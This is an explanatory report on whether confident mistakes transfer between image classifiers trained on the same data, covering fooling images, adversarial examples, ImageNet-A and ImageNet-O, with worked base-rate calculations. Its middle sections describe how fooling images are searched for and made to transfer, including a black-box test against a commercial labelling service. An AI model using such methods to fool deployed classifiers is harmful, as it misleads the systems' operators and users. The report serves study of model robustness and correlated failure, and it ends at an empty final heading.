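# Confident mistakes shared by models trained on the same data

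## What does it mean for models to share a confident mistake?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Given a photograph, it might return "frog" or "truck". Most current image classifiers are neural networks. Developers adjust a network's internal numbers (its weights) until it gives the right answers on a large set of labelled examples, the training data, rather than writing rules for recognising a frog. The network then usually works well on new images of the same sort. On images unlike the training data, it often gives a wrong answer with near certainty. An input that fools one network in this way often fools others trained on the same dataset, even those with a different design.

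Using two classifiers to check each other relies on them failing on different inputs, so shared mistakes weaken the check. Shared mistakes also give an attacker a way to fool a classifier without access to it. The attacker can train a stand-in, search for an input that fools it, and hope that the same input fools the original. How often mistakes carry over depends a good deal on what counts as the same mistake, so the definitions need some care.

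### Softmax and the missing "none of these"

A typical classifier first computes one score for each class on its list. A formula known as softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. With K classes and scores o₁ to oₖ, the probability of class j is

p(j) = exp(oⱼ) / [exp(o₁) + exp(o₂) + … + exp(oₖ)]

Suppose the list is cat, dog and truck, and the scores are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts "cat", and its confidence (the probability of its top class) is 0.67.

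The three probabilities sum to one whatever the input. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) describes this as a closed world assumption that every input belongs to one of the K classes. Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores and keeps only their differences. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 yield the same 0.67 for "cat", even though such low scores might suggest that the image contains none of the three. For the same reason, an image can get a high confidence without looking much like the winning class. Bendale and Boult (2015) point out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that lowering the scores of the other classes is enough.

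A developer can reject every answer whose probability falls below some threshold. Bendale and Boult found that this helps somewhat, but that only a small fraction of unknown inputs spread the probability thinly enough to be rejected. A classifier that can answer "none of these" needs an explicit addition. One option is an extra class, which *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) calls a garbage or background class, trained on examples of things that belong to no other class. But nobody can collect examples of everything a camera might see. Bendale and Boult's alternative, OpenMax, replaces softmax and needs no such examples. It compares the pattern of scores for an input with the average pattern for the class in question, and shifts probability to an "unknown" class when the two are unusually far apart.

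This research often uses three datasets. MNIST contains 60,000 greyscale training images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 colour training images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. Most studies use the 2012 competition version of ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, many of which are dog breeds.

### What kind of input fools the model

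Researchers have used quite different inputs to show that classifiers err with confidence, and results for one kind need not hold for another.

Some of the inputs are meaningless images that look like static or abstract patterns to a person, but the network classifies them as digits or animals. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) calls them fooling images, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) calls them rubbish-class examples.

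Other inputs show real things that the training data lack. Bendale and Boult give the example of a photograph of rocks that an ImageNet network labels "baseball". A bus seen from an angle that no training photograph shows is a related case, but "bus" is on the list of classes, so the network could have been right. Meaningless images and images of missing objects or views are usually all called out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in the training data. The term is relative to a dataset, and Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that people have no finite training set against which to judge what is unfamiliar.

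Finally, small-perturbation adversarial examples are ordinary inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. In Bendale and Boult's example, nearly invisible changes to a picture of a hammerhead shark make the network label it "scuba diver". Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, distinguish these from fooling images by their distance from the training data. A fooling image is far from all of it by any reasonable measure, while a perturbed shark remains close to a real shark. The distinction may not be that clean, since they also argue that perturbed images lie slightly outside the range of natural ones.

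This report covers meaningless images and missing objects or views. It also uses results on small perturbations as supporting evidence, labelled as such, because so much of the research on transfer between models concerns them.

### Three ways to count a shared mistake

Most experiments on this question find inputs that one network, the source model, gets wrong, and then test those inputs on another network, the target model. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives the most popular way to score the result, the "fooling rate". If P inputs fool the source model and Q of those also fool the target model, the fooling rate is Q/P.

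That figure measures *error transfer*, which means that the target model also gets the input wrong, whether or not it makes the same mistake as the source model. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) therefore splits the outcomes into "unfooled", "different mistake" and "same mistake". The share of same mistakes measures *label transfer*, which means that the target model gives the same wrong class as the source model. *Confidence transfer* requires the target model's wrong answer to exceed a stated confidence threshold.

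The hypothetical experiment below shows how much these can differ. Each of the ten images has a correct class, the source model misclassifies all ten with confidence above 0.9, and the threshold for confidence transfer is also 0.9.

| Image | Right class | Source model | Target model | Target confidence | Error transfer | Label transfer | Confidence transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | frog | frog | 0.95 | yes | yes | yes |
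| 2 | ship | truck | truck | 0.61 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | dog | horse | horse | 0.55 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | bird | airplane | deer | 0.93 | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | truck | ship | automobile | 0.70 | yes | no | no |
| 6 | deer | dog | horse | 0.48 | yes | no | no |
| 7 | horse | deer | dog | 0.66 | yes | no | no |
| 8 | frog | bird | cat | 0.52 | yes | no | no |
| 9 | airplane | bird | ship | 0.58 | yes | no | no |
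| 10 | automobile | truck | automobile | 0.81 | no | no | no |
| **Total** | | | | | **9 of 10** | **3 of 10** | **2 of 10** |

Both models misclassified 90% of the images, but they gave the same wrong class on only three, and both were highly confident in it only on image 1. When every input has a right class, neither label transfer nor confidence transfer can exceed error transfer, but label transfer can be higher or lower than confidence transfer.

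Two models that both misclassify an image may not choose the same wrong class, and if they do, they may not both be highly confident in it. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested small perturbations on five ImageNet networks. Of the images designed to cause any error, 61% to 95% also fooled a second network. Of a separate set designed to produce a particular wrong class, at most 4% led a second network to give that class. Nguyen and colleagues found that two ImageNet networks gave the same top class to about 64% of fooling images, but both did so with 99% confidence for only about 6%.

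The measured rate of shared mistakes also depends on which cases are counted. Goodfellow and colleagues took perturbed digits that fooled a deep network and gave them to a much simpler classifier, which chose the deep network's wrong class 54.6% of the time. Leaving out the digits that the simpler classifier got right raised the figure to 84.6%. In the invented table, the same step would raise label transfer from three in ten to three in nine.

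Error transfer is useless for meaningless images. Static and the photograph of rocks have no right class, so any answer from a closed list is wrong, and error transfer between any two such classifiers is always 100%. Studies of small perturbations, such as those by Liu and colleagues and Waseda and colleagues, avoid the problem by starting from images that both models classify correctly, but a meaningless image has no correctly classified original. Goodfellow and colleagues instead count an error on a rubbish-class example only when some class receives a probability above 0.5, so their error rate measures confidence. For inputs without a right class, it is more informative to measure whether the target model gives the same class as the source model, and how confidently.

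### Why every figure needs a base rate

A transfer rate is hard to interpret alone because the target model might have made the same mistakes on inputs unrelated to the source model. The base rate is how often it does so on comparable inputs that nobody selected to fool the source model. The fooling rate Q/P does not correct for the base rate.

A network can give confident answers even to random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of noise to an MNIST network, which gave some digit a probability above 0.5 for 98.35% of them. If a researcher searched for images that fool a different network and found that 98% of them also drew a confident answer from this one, those images would be drawing confident answers no more often than random noise does.

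Liu and colleagues ran a control for error transfer. They added random noise, about as strong as their deliberate perturbations, to their test photographs, and GoogLeNet, one of the five networks, misclassified 33% of the noisy images. It misclassified 95% of the images made to fool VGG-16, another of the networks. Most of the 95% is therefore real transfer, though a third of the images might well have been misclassified anyway.

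Label transfer needs a different calculation of chance agreement. Two models that picked uniformly at random among 1,000 classes would agree 0.1% of the time, but real networks predict some classes more often than others. In the noise experiment, the MNIST network labelled 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s, and a similar network trained on CIFAR-10 labelled 49.7% of its false positives as frogs. To find the agreement expected by chance, one multiplies the two models' shares for each class and adds up the products. If a second MNIST network also labelled 45.3% of its false positives as 5s, that digit alone would contribute 0.453 × 0.453, or about 21%, whereas equally likely digits would give 10% in total.

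ImageNet networks show a milder version of the same skew. Among the images that Liu and colleagues made to fool VGG-16, the most common wrong answer was "jigsaw puzzle", at 15% for VGG-16 and 12% for ResNet-50. If the two networks chose their wrong answers independently at those rates, they would agree on "jigsaw puzzle" 1.8% of the time. That is eighteen times the 0.1% agreement expected across all classes if wrong answers were spread evenly over the 1,000 classes. The two networks gave the same wrong class for about 23% of the images that both got wrong, so the skew explains some of their agreement, but apparently not most of it.

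A related correction applies when nobody has selected the inputs at all and the question is simply whether two models fail on the same ones. Two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of inputs, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, remove this effect with a measure they call error consistency:

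κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of zero means the models' errors overlap no more than chance, and a κ of one means they overlap completely. If the two classifiers above agreed on 93% of inputs, κ would be only 0.26. Error consistency ignores which wrong class each model chose, so it does not replace label transfer.

Researchers have not settled on the best way to set the chance level, and recent work on it comes mostly from language models answering multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one collection of tests, HELM, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also treats all wrong options as equally likely.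 Because some wrong options are more tempting than others, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates the chance level for each question from the wrong answers of the remaining models. This test is stricter, but if the remaining models learned from the same data, subtracting what they have in common may also subtract part of the effect under study.

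### Changing the model or changing the data

If models share mistakes because they share training data, redesigning a model without changing its data may not remove those mistakes. Testing this idea requires distinguishing two kinds of remedy. A *model-only change* alters the architecture, the training procedure, the way several networks combine their answers, or the processing of the output, and uses no inputs from outside the original dataset. For example, OpenMax uses the network's scores on the existing training images. A *data change* adds, removes or relabels training examples. Nguyen and colleagues did this when they added a 1,001st class of 9,000 fooling images to ImageNet. A garbage class is also a data change because it adds training examples.

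Adversarial training is a borderline case, but training on perturbed copies counts here as a model-only change because nobody has to gather new images or decide what they show. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial training as including adversarial examples in the training set, which sounds like a data change. In the version that Goodfellow and colleagues used, the network trains with equal weight on each original example and a slightly perturbed copy of it. The procedure computes the copy from the original and the network's current state, and the copy keeps the original's label. Training on noise or fooling images that belong to no class counts as a data change, even when a computer generates all of them.

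## Do meaningless images that fool one network also fool others?

Many do, but the rate depends on how researchers make the images and how similar the two networks are. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, two ImageNet networks of the same design gave the same top class to almost two-thirds of the images, while two networks of different designs did so for about a fifth. In later searches, the rate between different designs ranged from under 1% to over 80%. Few of these experiments measured whether the second network was also highly confident.

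### Breeding an image for every class

Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that two convolutional networks (networks that scan an image with small learned filters) would classify with high confidence. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, misclassified 42.6% of ordinary test photographs. LeNet, trained on MNIST, misclassified 0.94% of ordinary digits. Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of candidate images and keeps the best. The algorithm needs the network's output probabilities but not its weights.

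The particular algorithm, MAP-Elites, stores one champion image for each class and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a stored image at random and make a randomly altered copy.
2. Run the copy through the network and read off the probability of every class.
3. Wherever the copy scores higher for a class than that class's champion, make the copy the new champion.

Suppose the algorithm alters a copy of the "starfish" champion, and the network gives the altered copy a probability of 0.30 for "starfish" and 0.12 for "jellyfish". If the stored starfish champion scores 0.45 and the jellyfish champion 0.08, the copy replaces only the jellyfish champion. One search can therefore work on all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once. The procedure doesn't reward images for looking meaningless, and Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures.

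How the algorithm randomly alters an image depends on how it stores the image. In the *direct encoding*, an image is a list of pixel values that starts as random noise. Each value has a 10% chance of changing at first, and that chance halves every 1,000 generations. The resulting images look like television static.

The other encoding stores a formula instead of pixels. A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, is a small network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. Evolution adds nodes to this network and changes its connections. Passing the horizontal coordinate through a bell curve makes the image symmetrical from left to right, and passing the vertical coordinate through a sine wave makes a pattern repeat from top to bottom. The results tend to contain stripes, grids and repeated shapes. CPPNs can also draw recognisable things. On the website Picbreeder,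 people bred CPPN images by picking the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label often fitted the name the breeder had given the picture.

Gradient ascent, the third method, does need the weights. For each pixel, it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the probability of a chosen class, then moves all the pixels a small step in the helpful direction:

new image = old image + step size × (gradient of the class probability with respect to the pixels)

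Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the probability the network gave to a chosen class, stopping when it reached 99.99%. Most of the resulting images were unrecognisable.

### How confident the source model was

On MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. On ImageNet, the directly encoded images had a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had an image that scored 99% or more. The CPPN images reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations.

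The same network had a median confidence of 60.3% on the 50,000 real photographs in the ImageNet validation set, and 86.7% on those it classified correctly. It was therefore about as confident about a typical CPPN image as about a photograph it classified correctly.

The figure for static was low because the search was too short. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiment on AlexNet and got a median of 25.89% with about 8,000 trial images per class, as in the original. With 50,000 per class, the median rose to 99.91%. Static can fool an ImageNet network about as thoroughly as CPPN patterns can, but an evolutionary search takes longer to find static that does.

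Many CPPN images also contain some features of the class, so they are not entirely meaningless. The starfish image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the baseball image has red stitching on white. People would not name the object unprompted, but once they know the class they can often see what led to the network's answer. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the repeated elements in these images, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the repetition had raised it.

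Any network trained on the same baseball photographs might learn red stitching on white as a cue, so an image with that pattern that fools one network could also fool the others. But a particular arrangement of static might fool only the network that guided the search.

### Trying the images on a second network

In *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen and colleagues tested transfer using only CPPN images. They evolved images on one network and tested them on another, first with pairs that differed only in their random initial weights, then with AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs but were trained on the same ImageNet photographs. A and B below are the two networks in each same-design pair.

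| Source model → target model | Images | Same top class | Same top class, both at least 99% confident | Share of matches where the source model was more confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet A → B | 1,000 | 65.9% | 7.2% | 98.0% |
| ImageNet B → A | 1,000 | 62.8% | 5.0% | 95.1% |
| **ImageNet average** | | **64.4%** | **6.1%** | **96.6%** |
| MNIST A → B | 300 | 48.7% | 27.3% | 95.9% |
| MNIST B → A | 300 | 43.3% | 27.3% | 88.5% |
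| **MNIST average** | | **46.0%** | **27.3%** | **92.2%** |
| GoogLeNet → AlexNet | 1,000 | 20.7% | not reported | not reported |
| AlexNet → GoogLeNet | 1,000 | 17.3% | not reported | not reported |

The joint confidence threshold is 99.99% in the original paper's prose but 99% in the table and its caption, and 99% is the safer reading. On MNIST, the source model was the more confident one in an average of 92.18% of matches, and in one direction the figure was 88.5%. The prose describes the average as a minimum, which can mislead.

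### Label transfer is strong and confidence transfer is weaker

On ImageNet, random picks would match 0.1% of the time. The two networks with the same design matched about 640 times as often as that, and AlexNet and GoogLeNet matched about 170 to 210 times as often. On MNIST, where random picks would match 10% of the time, the average match rate was 46.0%, or 4.6 times chance.

The networks' tendency to predict some classes more often than others also cannot explain the observed agreement rates. The search keeps the best image found for each class, so the source model's labels should be spread almost evenly over the classes. A target model that labelled every image "jigsaw puzzle" would then match the source model only on the one image in 1,000 made for that class. Chance agreement stays near 0.1% whichever classes the target model predicts most often.

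Joint confidence is much rarer, with both networks at 99% or above in only about one in ten of the ImageNet matches. The threshold accounts for some of this, because the source model often fell short of 99% as well. The median confidence in the main experiment was 88.11%, so more than half of the images must have scored below 99% on the network that guided the search. If the images in the transfer test were similar, the joint figure could not have reached 50%, and at least 12% of the images with 99% confidence on the source model must have kept both their class and their confidence on the target model. The true share could be much higher, because Nguyen and colleagues did not report how many of the images reached 99% on the source model.

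On MNIST, well over half of the matches passed the threshold. This result is harder to interpret because MNIST networks also give confident answers to a lot of random noise. Nguyen and colleagues did not report a proper base rate, which would be the share of unselected CPPN patterns on which both networks give the same digit with 99% confidence.

The last column of the table suggests that the search exploits both weaknesses that the two networks share and weaknesses specific to the source model. If the images relied only on features that both networks had learned equally well, each network would be more confident in about half of the matches. The source model was more confident in over nine out of ten, so part of each image's score came from quirks of that model. The rest was enough to produce the same class on a network that was not used in the search.

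Agreement was 64.4% when only the initial weights differed and about 19% when the design differed too. The lower figure comes from one pair of networks, and GoogLeNet was also considerably more accurate than AlexNet, so the drop may not be due to design alone. Some images do fool different designs together, since a search run against three networks at once still found images that were classified confidently for many classes.

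### The patterns for 9, 6 and 2

Images evolved for the digits 9, 6 and 2 fooled both MNIST networks most often. Independent runs of the search also converged on similar designs for each of these digits, despite making different random changes. Because the patterns recurred across runs and fooled a second network, they are unlikely to be accidents of one search or one set of weights.

Images for 2, for example, tend to have a horizontal bar in the lower half, where a handwritten 2 has its base stroke, and images for 1 tend to have vertical bars. The search only has to produce something that distinguishes the digit from the other nine, not a whole digit, and a second network trained on the same handwriting has to make the same distinction.

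ImageNet classes seem to have more patterns that can fool a network. In one run, the images for three kinds of lizard looked alike, but another run produced a different-looking pattern for the same three lizards. If a class has several such patterns, a search may find one that the second network gives less weight. That would help explain why many images fool both networks and many others fool only the first.

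### Plain gradient ascent transfers poorly

Nguyen and colleagues did not test their static or gradient-ascent images on other networks. Some of the later evidence on gradient ascent comes from research on *class inversion*, which uses a trained network to generate a recognisable picture of each class. To make the pictures recognisable, the methods penalise images that look unnatural.

*Dreaming to Distill* (2019) compared two such methods, DeepDream and DeepInversion, on the ImageNet network ResNet-50 and tested the images on four other ImageNet networks. DeepDream penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. DeepInversion adds a penalty when the image's features inside the network differ from averages the network stored during training on real photographs.

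The table gives the share of images that each target model assigned to the intended class.

| Method | VGG-11 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDream | 6.7% | 13.9% | 27.6% | 28.0% |
| DeepInversion | 80.1% | 90.9% | 92.7% | 94.4% |

The DeepInversion images show recognisable balloons and volcanoes, so a network that answers "volcano" has hardly made a mistake. Still, the comparison suggests that images with more of the structure of real photographs transfer better to other networks. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports a similar tendency for small perturbations. In one example, an image of a cat that was altered to be classified as a computer, even from different viewpoints, gained features that looked like computer parts.

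Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to newer designs in *Plug-In Inversion*. One of their source models was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to combine, instead of scanning with filters. They made one image per ImageNet class and classified the images with a range of convolutional networks, transformers and simpler patch-based networks. On average, DeepDream images from the transformer received the intended class 35.2% of the time, compared with 77.0% for images from their own method, which optimises each image to keep its intended class under random shifts of colour and position. Both averages appear to include the source model's own perfect score. The new method had no advantage when the source was ResMLP, one of the patch-based networks, averaging 49.2% against 51.3% for DeepDream.

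### Images built to transfer

Meaningless images that fool one network can also fool others. In 2023, researchers designed a gradient search to make fooling images that transfer between networks. They started from four kinds of meaningless image: all black, all white, and two kinds of random noise. They let each pixel change by at most 32 brightness levels, to keep the images unrecognisable.

Plain gradient ascent tends to rely on fine details that affect only the source model. The 2023 method makes such details less useful in three ways. It randomly resizes and pads the image before many of the steps, so a pattern has to work at several sizes and positions. It smooths the gradient across neighbouring pixels. It also carries part of each step's direction into the next, which reduces the influence of any single step.

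The researchers tested the method on four ImageNet networks: ResNet-50, Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 and VGG16. When they started from Gaussian noise and used ResNet-50 as the source model, DenseNet-121 assigned the intended class to 61.1% of the images, VGG16 to 34.2% and Inception-v3 to 14.7%. With plain gradient ascent, the figures were 3.1%, 0.8% and 1.3%, in the same order.

Transfer also depended on the direction. Images made on Inception-v3 never exceeded 4.5% on any of the other three networks.

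Searching against three of the networks together and testing on the fourth worked better still. The averages over the four possible choices of held-out network were:

| Starting image | Plain gradient ascent | Search built to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| All black | 39.0% | 64.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 2.9% | 47.5% |
| All white | 7.7% | 43.4% |
| Uniform noise | 0.5% | 8.2% |

The highest single result was 84.3%, for all-black starting images tested on DenseNet-121. Even the lowest average in the right-hand column is far above uniform chance. Plain gradient ascent therefore has low rates because it mostly finds unshared weaknesses first, not because the networks have few weaknesses in common.

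The choice of starting image made a surprisingly large difference. One possible reason is that uniform noise is itself a strong pattern, which may mask changes of 32 brightness levels, while a black image has no pattern to mask them. The experiment did not test this explanation.

The researchers also sent images to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial labelling service whose design and training data they did not know. They reported success for 63.4% of images that began as all black and 51.2% of those that began as all white, but only 0.2% of those that began as uniform noise. The scoring was lenient, because the service returns up to ten labels and any label similar in meaning to the target counted. For example, "animal" was a success for an image meant to be a shark. Without the score for unaltered black and white images, it is hard to know how much of the 63.4% is due to transfer. But some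 matches were quite specific, such as an image built for "hammer" that the service labelled "Hammer" with a confidence of 0.81.

These success rates measure label transfer. The study gave confidences for individual examples but not how often both networks were confident, and reported no test of whether people could recognise the images.

### Photographs pushed until nobody can recognise them

Another way to make an unrecognisable image is to start with a photograph that the network classifies correctly and alter it drastically without changing the network's answer. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed several gradient methods for this in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*. Borji (2026) reports in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* that the team's ImageNet images fooled the source model 80% to 99% of the time and other models less than 5% of the time.

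Borji repeated the test at three scales and measured how often a second network kept the original label. The average was about 97% on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where it fell to zero as the changes grew. The MNIST figure is weak evidence of shared mistakes, because the altered digits probably remained readable.

Unlike most work on fooling images, this experiment has a base rate. For each altered image, Borji made a control by adding random noise of the same overall strength to the original photograph. At the largest change on CIFAR-10, VGG-11 still gave the original label to 48.5% of the images made with ResNet-18 and to 14.5% of the controls. Five people shown such images named the right class about 8% of the time, though from only 12 judgements. Both networks were evidently responding to something the viewers could not use.

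On the ImageNet subset, however, the deliberate changes transferred no better than noise. VGG-16 kept the label on 12.5% of the images made with ResNet-152 and 15.5% of the controls.

This is weaker evidence about shared mistakes than the fooling-image tests, because the preserved label is the photograph's original, correct one. Some of the agreement on CIFAR-10 may come from faint remains of the original object. The gap between the ImageNet result and the high rates from 2023 may come partly from the search method. Both searches carried part of each step's direction over into the next, but Borji's did not use the 2023 method's random resizing or smoothed gradients.

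### Vision transformers, CLIP and vision-language models

Most studies of newer models create new images for each model, so they show that each model can be fooled but not whether the same image fools them all. Gupta and colleagues ran Nguyen's searches on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They also introduced a simpler search, SPOOF. It starts from a black image, changes one random colour value at a time and keeps the change if the target class becomes more probable. Within 50,000 trials per class, SPOOF reached median confidences of 96.85% on AlexNet, 98.02% on ResNet-50 and 99.61% on the transformer, while changing less than 4% of the pixels. The transformer was the easiest of the three to fool with static or sparse dots. Gupta and colleagues did not report testing one network's images on another.

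A network can be easy to fool and still be a poor source of transferable images. In Borji's CIFAR-10 tests, images made with a small vision transformer transferred worst. At the largest change, the number of these images on which other networks kept the label was 15% of the number they had classified correctly before the change, compared with 41% for images made with ResNet-18 and 21% for those made with VGG-11. Ghiasi and colleagues got higher rates from a transformer, but their images were supposed to look like the class.

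Unlike an ordinary classifier, CLIP learns from pictures paired with captions and scores how well any text fits any image, so a user can supply a new list of classes as text. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) found single images that match many captions at once. CLIP scored ten famous paintings at about 0.3 for their own titles and random noise at less than 0.2. One unrecognisable image scored about 0.54 for all ten titles. Another, made to match 25 ImageNet classes, outscored 99.92% of the real validation photographs in those classes. It also outscored an average of 87.3% of the photographs in the other 975 classes, which it was not made to match.

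That is transfer from one label to others within the same model. Freiberger and colleagues also fooled two related models, BLIP and SigLIP, and a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder. But they made new images for each model, and those images were altered photographs that still resembled the originals, so the results do not show whether a meaningless image made for CLIP would fool SigLIP.

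Borji tested CLIP on images made with an ordinary classifier. At the largest change on the ImageNet subset, CLIP chose the original class for 33% of the images made with ResNet-152, compared with 61% for noise of the same strength and 10% for random guessing. In this test, CLIP agreed with the source model less often after the deliberate changes than after noise.

Few cross-model tests of meaningless images include vision transformers or CLIP-type models, and apparently none include vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. The closest evidence comes from images degraded with black or noise, rather than images found by searching for ones that fool a model. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) gave several vision-language models the option to answer "unknown". Under heavy noise, the largest Qwen3 model tested chose it 81% of the time and Gemma-12B 78%, while LLaVA-7B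 and a smaller Qwen3 model never did. Because these rates differ so much, a transfer test would need a separate base rate for each model.

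## Do photographs and unusual views that fool one network also fool others?

Fooling images are found by a search and rarely look like anything a camera would record. Networks also fail on ordinary photographs and on familiar objects seen from odd angles, and they share many of these failures. The accuracy of several other networks fell from about 90% to about 2% on photographs that researchers selected because ResNet-50 got them wrong. Objects in random poses also fooled almost every network in an early test. But they did so whether or not anyone had selected the poses for fooling a network, so the best-known transfer figures for odd poses are weaker evidence of shared mistakes than they seem.

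### From 81,413 dragonfly photographs to 80

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected two sets of unmodified photographs that networks get wrong. One of them, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 photographs of things that are on ImageNet's list of classes. The team kept 200 of the 1,000 classes, choosing them so that any mix-up would be a glaring mistake. Taking a Persian cat for a candle is glaring, while taking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier is not. They downloaded photographs of each class from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, going by users' own labels and tags, and narrowed them down in three steps:

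1. Two versions of ResNet-50 classified ten crops of each photograph. The team discarded the photograph if any crop got the right answer, or if either network gave the right class a probability above 15%.
2. The team limited each confusion, such as a Persian cat labelled "lynx", to 15 photographs, so that a few common mix-ups would not dominate.
3. Graduate students looked through what remained and kept clear photographs that showed only one of the classes.

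For dragonflies, the team downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. The ResNet-50 filter cut these to 8,925, and the limit on repeated confusions cut them to 1,452. The students kept 80, about one in a thousand of the downloads, and could have kept hundreds more with more time.

The manual step matters because user tags are unreliable. A photograph tagged "dragonfly" might show only a pond. Every network would get it "wrong", and the mistake would appear to transfer perfectly even though the error is in the tag, not the networks. Checking by hand removes such cases, but it also makes the final set depend on the students' judgement.

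Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students, who had memorised the class list, would classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. The estimate is rough and may not hold for viewers who don't know the list, but it suggests that most of the photographs are not inherently ambiguous.

### How other networks did on ImageNet-A

The two networks used to filter ImageNet-A score zero on it by construction, so we have to test other networks to see whether they share the mistakes. The table gives scores for some of these other networks, along with results on the companion set ImageNet-O, explained below.

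| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Detection score on ImageNet-O (chance is 16.67%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% | 16.20% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% | 16.11% |
| VGG16 | 2.63% | 16.58% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% | 18.00% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 10.2% | 20.51% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% | 23.90% |
| DeiT-base (a vision transformer) | 28.2% | 24.8% |

Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of normal ImageNet photographs in these 200 classes right. DenseNet-121 got about 2% of the filtered photographs right, and guessing at random would give 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 did no better than DenseNet-121 and slightly worse than VGG16, so sharing the filter's design made no visible difference. The later designs in the table did better, but even the best failed on more than 70% of the filtered photographs.

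DenseNet-121's error rate was only about 10% on normal photographs, so its 98% error rate on the selected ones is meaningful. Normal ImageNet photographs are not a perfect control, because the candidates came from other websites and may have been harder to begin with. But the filter discarded 89% of the dragonfly downloads because a ResNet-50 had recognised the dragonfly in at least one crop or given it a fair probability, which suggests that the candidates were not drastically harder. DenseNet-121 is therefore unlikely to have failed on anything close to 98% of those downloads before the selection.

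Selecting examples that are hard for one model does not guarantee that they will be hard for others. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a result on text, where examples filtered to be hard for one language model, BERT, were not reliably hard for the weaker GPT-1.

These scores measure whether networks fail on the same images, not whether they give the same wrong label, and there is some reason to think that their wrong labels often differed. In successive frames of a swimming alligator, the predicted class jumped between unrelated answers, including "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". If one network's answer is that unstable, a second network could easily fail on the same frame with a different label. Other mistakes look more systematic. The team saw networks associate wood with nails, snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and any network trained on the same photographs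 could learn the same associations.

### Photographs of things missing from the list

ImageNet-O tests classifiers on photographs for which none of the available answers is right. Hendrycks and colleagues started from ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection gathered in the same way as ImageNet, and deleted everything in the usual 1,000 classes. From the rest, they kept photographs that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence, then selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. Some are close to a known class, such as those of *Tyrannosaurus rex*, since ImageNet has a triceratops class.

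Accuracy is meaningless for such photographs, so the team measured whether low confidence could identify them. They mixed the 2,000 photographs with normal ones from 200 known classes and ranked them all by the model's confidence, lowest first. A useful detector would put the unknown objects near the top. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which averages precision over every level of recall. Precision is the share of flagged photographs that show an unknown class, and recall is the share of unknown-class photographs that the detector flags. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so there are 10,000 normal photographs, and a random ranking scores 2,000 / 12,000, or 16.67%.

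DenseNet-121's confidence did not help distinguish unknown objects from known ones, even though researchers had selected the photographs using a different network. It scored 16.11% on this detection task, and DeiT-base scored only 24.8%, where perfect detection would be 100%.

These results lack a comparison with unselected photographs from ImageNet-22K. Networks may be fairly confident about many unknown objects, especially ones that resemble a known class. The near-chance scores show that several networks are confidently wrong on the same photographs, but without this comparison we can't tell how much of that is due to the selection.

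### Shared mistakes with and without high confidence

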